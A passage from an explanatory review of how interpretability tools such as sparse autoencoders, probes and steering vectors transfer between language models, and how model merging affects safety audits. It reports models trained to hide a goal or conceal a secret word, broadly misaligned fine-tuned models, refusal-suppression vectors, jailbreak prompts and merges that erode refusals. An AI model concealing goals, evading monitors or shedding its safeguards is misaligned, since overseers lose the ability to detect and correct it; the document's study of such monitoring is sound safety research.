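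$$\mathbf{f}=\sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}D\,\mathbf{h}_B+W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}}_B=U\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}+\mathbf{q}+\sum_i f_i\,U\mathbf{d}_i.$$

Each feature direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ becomes $U\mathbf{d}_i$, and the auditor can provisionally keep its label.

The moved SAE works poorly without further adjustment. The unexplained share of the variance rose from 21% in Gemma-2-2B to 42% in Gemma-2-9B, and from 11% to 39% for the GPT-2 pair. Part of the reason is that activations have 3,584 entries in the larger Gemma and 2,304 in the smaller, so the moved SAE receives only the information that survives translation down to 2,304 entries. If the translation drops some of the larger model's features, perhaps for abilities that the smaller one lacks, an auditor using this SAE won't see them.

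The moved SAE is more useful as a starting point for further training. In the Pythia pair, it reached about 90% explained variance with 30 to 50% less computation than an SAE trained from scratch. That saving accounts for the computation needed to fit the maps, about 1% of a full training run, but not for the computation used to train the small model's SAE.

Probes transferred better. Across eight classification tasks, a probe trained on the activations of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model was on average about as accurate on the 160-million-parameter model as a probe trained on that model. Probes built from a few SAE features also worked on most tasks, but they did badly at recognising programming and human languages until Chen and colleagues retrained them.

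The goal of steering was to make Gemma-2-9B answer English prompts in another language. The table gives the percentage of answers in the target language for some of the 20 languages tested.

| Target language | Vector made in Gemma-2-9B | Vector moved from Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| German | 85 | 83 |
| Spanish | 80 | 69 |
| Swedish | 79 | 31 |
| Danish | 65 | 14 |
| Czech | 55 | 0 |
| Greek | 87 | 4 |
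| French | 9 | 69 |

The vectors tended to transfer better for languages that are common in internet text. This is discouraging for auditors, because Greek clearly has a usable direction in the large model and the map still did not recover it. Oddly, the transferred French vector far outperformed the native one, as did the transferred vectors for Italian, Dutch and Portuguese, so a native vector's performance is not always a reliable upper limit for a transferred one.

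Chen and colleagues also compared how well different kinds of SAE feature transferred between the GPT-2 pair. Features for sentence structure, such as one that responds to the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently. Features for meaning, such as food or animals, tended to transfer either well or badly. Deception is a matter of meaning, so an auditor can't assume that a deception feature will transfer well.

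Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, got better results on refusal, a behaviour that matters for safety. They made a vector that suppresses refusal in Gemma-2-2B and moved it to Gemma-2-9B with an affine map. It worked about as well as the larger model's own vector, and moving a vector from the larger model to the smaller one worked too. On a set of multiple-choice tasks, including one about whether the model could reach its goals better by working in secret, the effects of moved and native vectors were mostly closely correlated.

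The refusal test averaged only 15 responses at each steering strength, and both models come from the same family. Bello and colleagues also cite concurrent work that found mixed or negative results for affine maps. They leave open whether a model with 100 million parameters could be used to steer one with 70 billion.

Tools that explain features may also work on other models. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains a model to describe SAE features in words and connects it to other language models through small adapters. A version built for a 27-billion-parameter model described a 1-billion-parameter model's features better than the small model's own version did. It brought no improvement for a 4-billion-parameter model, whose own version was already better.

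### Models from different families

Matching dimensions alone don't make a probe built for one model work on another. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers and activations with 4,096 entries, so a probe from one can be run on the other without any adjustment. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tested this in both directions on two safety datasets, and the average AUROC was 49.7 out of 100, about the same as random guessing.

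The paper's alternative, which requires no fitted map, describes each activation by its similarity to a fixed set of reference points, or anchors, here the activations for 600 single tokens. An input may resemble the same anchors in two models even if their coordinates differ. This method helped a great deal in three of the four cases. In the fourth, a probe moved from Mistral to Llama had an AUROC of 42.9, worse than guessing. An auditor without labelled examples from Llama could not have told whether the transfer had worked.

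### One dictionary for several models

Instead of moving a finished SAE, researchers can train one dictionary on several models from the start. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, published at ICML, did this for three image models, DinoV2, SigLIP and a vision transformer (ViT). Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all share the same 6,144 features. At each training step, the program picks one model $i$ at random, encodes its activations $A^{(i)}$ into feature values $Z$, and uses those values to reconstruct the activations of all the models. The loss is the total error,

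$$\sum_{j}\lVert A^{(j)}-ZD^{(j)}\rVert_F,$$

where $D^{(j)}$ holds model $j$'s version of each feature direction. Feature 500 therefore has to mean something similar in every model, or the reconstructions suffer.

More than 1,000 features were active equally often in all three models, but not always on the same images. For the hundred or so most important features, activations in all three models agreed 50 to 80% of the time, and agreement was lower for less important features. Only 23% of the shared features for SigLIP, 26% for DinoV2 and 38% for ViT had a close match in an SAE trained on that model alone.

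The loss favours features that every model has, because they reduce three errors at once. A dangerous feature peculiar to one model reduces only one, so the shared dictionary is more likely to leave it out. Thasarathan and colleagues still found some features that were active only in DinoV2, including several for perspective lines and tilted views, and an auditor could search for features peculiar to a new model in the same way. *SharedSAE* (2026) has since applied the idea of a shared dictionary to language models.

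A shared dictionary needs new training whenever a model is added. *Atlas-Alignment* (Puri, Berend and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps one labelled SAE for Gemma-2-2B fixed and aligns each new model to it. The method runs the same 500,000 short texts through both models and looks for the rotation or reflection that best matches the SAE's features to the new model's activations. An auditor can then choose labelled features and search for where the new model represents them. In one example, a search using features about secrets and deception led to two relevant neurons in layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B.

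Puri and colleagues checked whether the translated direction for a feature ranked the same texts highly as the original did, using GPT-2, Qwen, Ministral and Llama models. The average precision was 0.36 to 0.49, far above the 0.046 expected by chance but well below a perfect score of 1. In a second test, the method had to find a known neuron in Llama from texts about that neuron's subject. It scored 0.97, where 1 means that the right neuron always came first. However, the test included only 454 neurons, all with reliable descriptions, and a deception feature might be less clearly defined.

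The fitting method mattered a lot. Ordinary linear regression scored 0.03 on the second test, close to chance. This is consistent with the success of affine maps between Gemma models, because those maps connect two sets of raw activations, whereas here one side is a sparse dictionary with 16,000 features. Steering worked too, most strongly when Puri and colleagues intervened in several layers at once. But an auditor can search only for concepts in the labelled dictionary, which excludes anything that Gemma-2-2B doesn't represent or that its SAE missed.

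### A tool can fail on new data within one model

Even a perfect translation would carry over the original tool's mistakes. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) used only Gemma 2 and looked for a signal of whether the model can answer a question. They trained linear probes and selected sparse autoencoder features on a standard set of reading-comprehension questions, some of which the accompanying passage doesn't answer. On held-out questions of the same kind, the probes were about 90% accurate and the best single features about 80%.

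They then tested the probe and SAE features on other kinds of questions. The probe and several SAE features did well on a set of equations with an undefined variable. Another set asked for the age of either a real celebrity or someone with an unfamiliar name. The probe did badly on this set, while a few SAE features did considerably better. The features did poorly on a set of yes-or-no questions. Across all the new sets, SAE features ranged from almost random to better than the probe.

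The dictionary contained good features for some of the sets where the selected features had failed, but the search on reading-comprehension questions hadn't picked them. Combining several of the selected features didn't beat the best single one on new data. An auditor who moves a tool to a second model therefore needs to test it there on examples unlike those used to build it.

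## What do model merging and shared representations mean for AI safety?

Model merging combines the weights of two or more trained models into one, without further training. Auditors who have inspected each original model can't assume their findings apply to the merged one, because it may behave in ways that none of the originals did. Whether the findings still apply depends on how merging affects the models' internal features.

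### Why averaging two separately trained networks fails

The simplest merge averages each weight in one network with the weight in the same position in the other. For example, two small networks, A and B, might each have two inputs and two hidden units. In A, the first unit has weights $(1,0)$, so it passes on the first input, and the second has weights $(0,1)$, so it passes on the second input. A outputs its first unit minus its second. B has the same units in reverse order and outputs its second unit minus its first. Given inputs 3 and 1, both networks output 2.

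In the average, both hidden units have weights $(0.5,0.5)$. The output weights, $(1,-1)$ in A and $(-1,1)$ in B, cancel to $(0,0)$, so the merged network outputs 0 for every input. Reordering B's units first, along with their output weights, turns B into a copy of A, and averaging then does no harm. For layer $i$ of a larger network, the repaired merge is

$$W_i=\gamma W_i^A+(1-\gamma)\,P_iW_i^BP_{i-1}^\top,$$

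where $\gamma$ is A's share, usually one half, and $P_i$ reorders B's units in that layer. The last factor accounts for the reordering of the layer before.

Real networks are rarely exact reorderings of each other, especially if they learned different tasks. *ZipIt! Merging Models from Different Tasks without Training* (Stoica, Bolya and colleagues, 2023), also presented at the first UniReps, therefore matches units by what they respond to. The method runs a small set of images through both networks, finds the pairs of units whose activations correlate best, and replaces each pair with its average. Both units in a pair may come from the same network. If one network has two nearly identical detectors for dogs' ears, merging them loses little and leaves room for something that only the other network has.

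In one test, each network had learned five of the ten classes in a small image collection. Plain averaging got 43% of images right across all ten classes, reordering 58% and ZipIt! 79%, compared with 87% for running both networks side by side. On a harder test with 200 classes per network, averaging scored 0.3%, about the same as guessing, and reordering and ZipIt! both scored 8.6%. The score reached 60.9% only when Stoica and colleagues merged the first 10 of 50 layers and kept the rest separate. These networks evidently had much more in common in their early layers than in their later ones.

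### Adding changes to a common base

Merging is much easier when the models are fine-tuned versions of one base, since their neurons are already in the same order. Let $\theta_{\text{base}}$ be the base model's weights and $\theta_t$ its weights after fine-tuning on task $t$. The difference, $\tau_t=\theta_t-\theta_{\text{base}}$, is called a task vector, and the merged model is

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\theta_{\text{base}}+\alpha\sum_t\tau_t.$$

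Suppose a weight is 2.0 in the base model, 2.3 in a mathematics version and 1.9 in a coding version. The changes are 0.3 and −0.1, so $\alpha=0.5$ gives 2.1, the average of the two versions' weights. A larger $\alpha$ keeps more of each change.

Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025), in *On Task Vectors and Gradients*, a paper from the third UniReps, explain why adding changes from separate training runs can produce a model that does both tasks. Training reduces a loss $L_t$, which measures the model's errors on task $t$, by moving the weights against the loss's gradient, the direction in which it rises fastest. One step of size $\eta$ gives $\tau_t=-\eta\nabla L_t(\theta_{\text{base}})$. Adding the task vectors then gives

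$$\theta_{\text{base}}-\alpha\eta\,\nabla\sum_tL_t(\theta_{\text{base}}),$$

which is exactly one step of training on all the tasks together.

After the first step, merging only approximates joint training, because each separately trained model computes its next gradient at its own weights. For example, suppose a single weight starts at 0, with losses $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$ and $\tfrac12(\theta-3)^2$, $\eta=0.1$ and $\alpha=1$. The first step moves the separate models to 0.1 and 0.3, which add up to 0.4, the same value joint training reaches. The second step moves them to 0.19 and 0.57, a total of 0.76, while joint training reaches 0.72. Zhou and colleagues proved that, for small steps, this gap shrinks with the square of the step size. Their proof assumes plain gradient descent, and developers mostly use more elaborate methods. On seven image benchmarks, merging models after one pass through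 their training data worked about as well as merging fully trained ones.

If the approximation held well, merging a safety-trained model with a coding model would be much like training one model on both. But *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (Zhou and Rodolà, 2026), a later paper with the same lead author, shows that the approximation can fail badly. (The paper is labelled as part of the UniReps 2026 proceedings, so a fourth edition seems to be going ahead in some form, although it isn't on NeurIPS's list.) Zhou and Rodolà merged activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. They had two oracles, each trained on a different task, and a third trained on both tasks. The test was to extract a secret word that another model had learned to conceal.

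The jointly trained oracle succeeded 23.7% of the time, while the two single-task oracles succeeded at most 9.5% of the time. No merge of those two exceeded 12.6%. The best weighted sum of their task vectors accounted for only 37% of the joint oracle's task vector, measured by squared length. So auditors can't count on getting a good inspection tool by merging separately trained oracles.

### What happens to the features

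*Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging* (Horn and Elliott, 2024) follows individual features through both operations. Horn and Elliott presented it at a different workshop, RepL4NLP, in 2025. Their base model was a one-layer transformer trained on English text and Python code. They fine-tuned one copy on Lua, another programming language, and a second copy on simple children's stories, then merged the two. They trained a separate SAE on each of the four models and counted a feature as persisting if its activations correlated above 80% with those of a feature in the next model.

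Out of a dictionary with 16,384 entries, only 959 of the base model's features survived in either fine-tuned model. In the merged model, 1,210 features could be traced to a parent. Of these, 729 had emerged during fine-tuning and 481 came from the base model. Many of the surviving features were generic, such as those for punctuation. A feature for variable assignment persisted in all four models, while one for Python's error handling had no close match after training on Lua.

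These losses look much worse than the results for Mistral-7B, but the comparison isn't quite fair. One SAE served both versions of Mistral-7B, while Horn and Elliott trained a new SAE each time, and two SAEs can divide up the same activations differently. Some features that seem to have disappeared may still be there in another form. Horn and Elliott's model was also tiny, and its new training data was very different from the old.

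In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) asked whether fine-tuning removes an old capability or only hides it. They presented a version of the paper at the first UniReps. In one experiment, they trained a small transformer to count the letter *a* in a string, then fine-tuned it to count *b*. Some of the fine-tuning data always had one more *b* than *a*, so the model could count the *b*s correctly there by counting the *a*s and adding one.

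Fine-tuning seems mostly to have added what Jain and colleagues call a wrapper, a thin addition that leaves the old capability largely in place. A linear probe could still recover the number of *a*s from the fine-tuned model's activations, and removing 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the old behaviour. Larger training steps sometimes did more lasting damage to the old capability.

They found something similar in models that write short stories. They fine-tuned models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. With one fine-tuning method, the share of stories with a twist rose from 12% to 56% in 30 steps. A control model that had never learned twists also started at 12% but reached only 31%.

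If safety training is a wrapper too, a model that refuses dangerous requests still has the underlying capability, and later changes to its weights could expose it. Jain and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on an unrelated task might accidentally do so. The same finding could also help auditors, because a probe may detect a capability that the model no longer shows. But Jain and colleagues tested small models on simple tasks, so we can only infer that the finding applies to safety training in large models. The finding that Gemma's refusals rely on features already in the base model's dictionary is consistent with that inference.

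### Does safety training survive a merge?

Merging sometimes preserves a model's safety training, depending on the models and the method. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, merged a model trained for safety with four others trained for mathematics, code, following instructions and multilingual tasks. In a 4-billion-parameter model, simple averaging never preserved refusal on more than about 25% of harmful requests, but the best method reached 68.5%. In a 0.8-billion-parameter model, no method got above 24%. Of the merging studies in this part, only Zhou and Rodolà's comes from UniReps.

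A merge can also keep one safety behaviour and destroy another. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a 1-billion-parameter model to grade how harmful a medical request is and another to refuse attempts to get round its safeguards. The merged models still refused 81 to 85% of those attempts, close to the refusal-trained copy's 88%. But their accuracy at grading harm fell from 77% to at most 12.9%, worse than guessing among the four grades, and an evaluation that measured only refusals would have missed this loss. The refusal training had changed the weights four to five times as much as the grading training, which probably helped it to dominate the merged models.

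Some merging methods aim to protect safety. *LED-Merging* (2025) reports that a merge of a safety-trained model and a coding model complied with 14.75% of harmful requests, compared with 61.25% for the coding model and 21.5% for the safety-trained one. By contrast, *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) found that merging an instruction-tuned model back towards its base lowered its safety scores on a toxicity test to around the base model's level.

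Zhou and Rodolà tested merging with misaligned models, which had learned to give bad medical or financial advice and had also begun to behave badly on unrelated questions. Merging two such models preserved 83 to 96% of the broad misbehaviour. Merging one in equal parts with a harmless model nearly eliminated the broad misbehaviour, but the narrow bad advice declined more slowly. In one mix that was 40% harmless, 10% of the broad misbehaviour remained, compared with 37% of the bad medical advice. An auditor who asked only general questions might therefore clear a model that still gives bad medical advice.

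Zhou and Rodolà conclude that an audit of one part describes the merged model only if the other parts share the audited behaviour. They merged adapters, which are small sets of changes added to a fixed base model, so the pattern may differ for merged whole models. Still, the evidence is strong enough that a merged model needs its own safety evaluation.

### The case for using shared representations in oversight

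If models do share features, auditors could reuse probes and labelled dictionaries across models. Nanda stressed in his 80,000 Hours interview that monitoring has to be cheap to run, and probes already are. Reuse would instead reduce the work of preparing to audit each new model, because auditors would have fewer labelled examples to collect and fewer dictionaries to train.

Researchers could also develop tools on small models, where experiments need less compute, and then apply them to large ones. The transfer experiments between Pythia models are a modest example. Comparing two versions of a model using the same dictionary could show what an update or merge had changed, and auditors could start with those changes.

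Most of this case is inference. The transfer experiments tested individual steps, such as whether a transferred probe classifies correctly, but not whether transferred tools help auditors find a hidden danger sooner, or at all. Nanda described an exercise in which Anthropic researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it. Most of them did, and a team with an SAE won easily. That result is encouraging for SAEs, but it doesn't show how well a transferred SAE would do.

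The standard the case has to meet also matters. Nanda once hoped that researchers might understand everything important inside a model. He now thinks interpretability has a high chance of being a "medium big deal", and doesn't expect it, or anything else, to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive. In the review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), including Nanda, likewise write that the field has a long way to go before it can monitor models for dangerous reasoning or predict how they will act in new situations. So the objections below count against relying on shared representations alone, but researchers may still be able to use them to save work.

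### Concepts that only the stronger model has

A tool built on a weaker model can detect only what that model represents. Sharkey and colleagues argue that an AI system that outperforms human-designed tools in some science must represent something about the world that people don't yet know. By the same reasoning, a stronger model probably has concepts a weaker one lacks, and it might use them in ways an auditor would want to know about.

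The best reply to this objection is that researchers can sometimes find and learn unfamiliar concepts. Nanda's example is AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program. Researchers chose chess problems that it could solve and grandmasters couldn't, and used them to teach the grandmasters one of its concepts. Nanda added that this was hard work, that chess is easier than most subjects, and that he knew of no other case. Auditors could also use a transferred dictionary to account for the familiar part of a new model and concentrate on the remainder. But the remainder can be large, and a rare concept may contribute very little to it. Auditors therefore can't treat a transferred audit as complete, but most of its savings on familiar concepts remain.

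### High average similarity and one dangerous difference

Friedman and colleagues found that models with similar representations can make different predictions. Choudhary and colleagues' models show that a small change to the weights, in the right place, can also have a large effect on behavior. The refusal-trained copy's weights had a cosine similarity above 0.9998 to the base model's in every layer, yet it refused 88% of attempts to get round its safeguards, compared with 29% for the base model.

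Auditors can avoid relying on an average by testing a transferred probe on the property they care about, or by comparing two models feature by feature and investigating whatever doesn't match. The second approach can produce far too many mismatches to check by hand. In Horn and Elliott's experiment, about 94% of the base model's features had no counterpart in either fine-tuned model. Comparison looks more practical when it starts from a specific behaviour, as the study of Gemma's refusals did.

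### Shared blind spots

If all models represent the world in much the same way, they may all miss the same things. A language model that supervises another could then overlook its mistakes, and an input that fools a probe on one model might fool the translated probe on every other model. Zhou and Rodolà checked for the first risk because they used a language model to judge which answers were misaligned. A second judge from a different developer mostly agreed with the first, but two models can share a bias, so Zhou and Rodolà also asked a person to rate 62 answers. The person's agreement with the first judge was 0.80, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is reassuring for this task, but it comes from one person and a small sample.

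One remedy, which Nanda favours, is to combine methods that fail in different ways. He described tests of prompts written to trick a model into helping with something harmful. The model often did help, but its activations still represented the request as harmful, so a probe could catch what the refusal training had missed. Nanda cautioned that few people have yet had a chance to attack probes seriously. The experiments also do not show whether an attack on one model's probe would work on another's, which matters most for shared tools.

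### Access to the model's internals

Every method of this kind needs a model's activations, and people who can only send prompts and read answers can't record activations. Many outside auditors therefore can't use these methods on the closed models they might most want to check.

Developers have access, so the objection is more about who runs the audit than whether it can work. An outside group could build a probe on an open model and give the developer the probe, the text needed to fit the map, and a set of test cases. The developer could then run the audit without releasing its weights. This arrangement is an inference from how the methods work. The outside group would also still have to trust the developer's report. Without the developer's cooperation, auditors would have to study an open model as a stand-in for the closed one. The two models would usually come from different families,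 and transfer has been least reliable between families.
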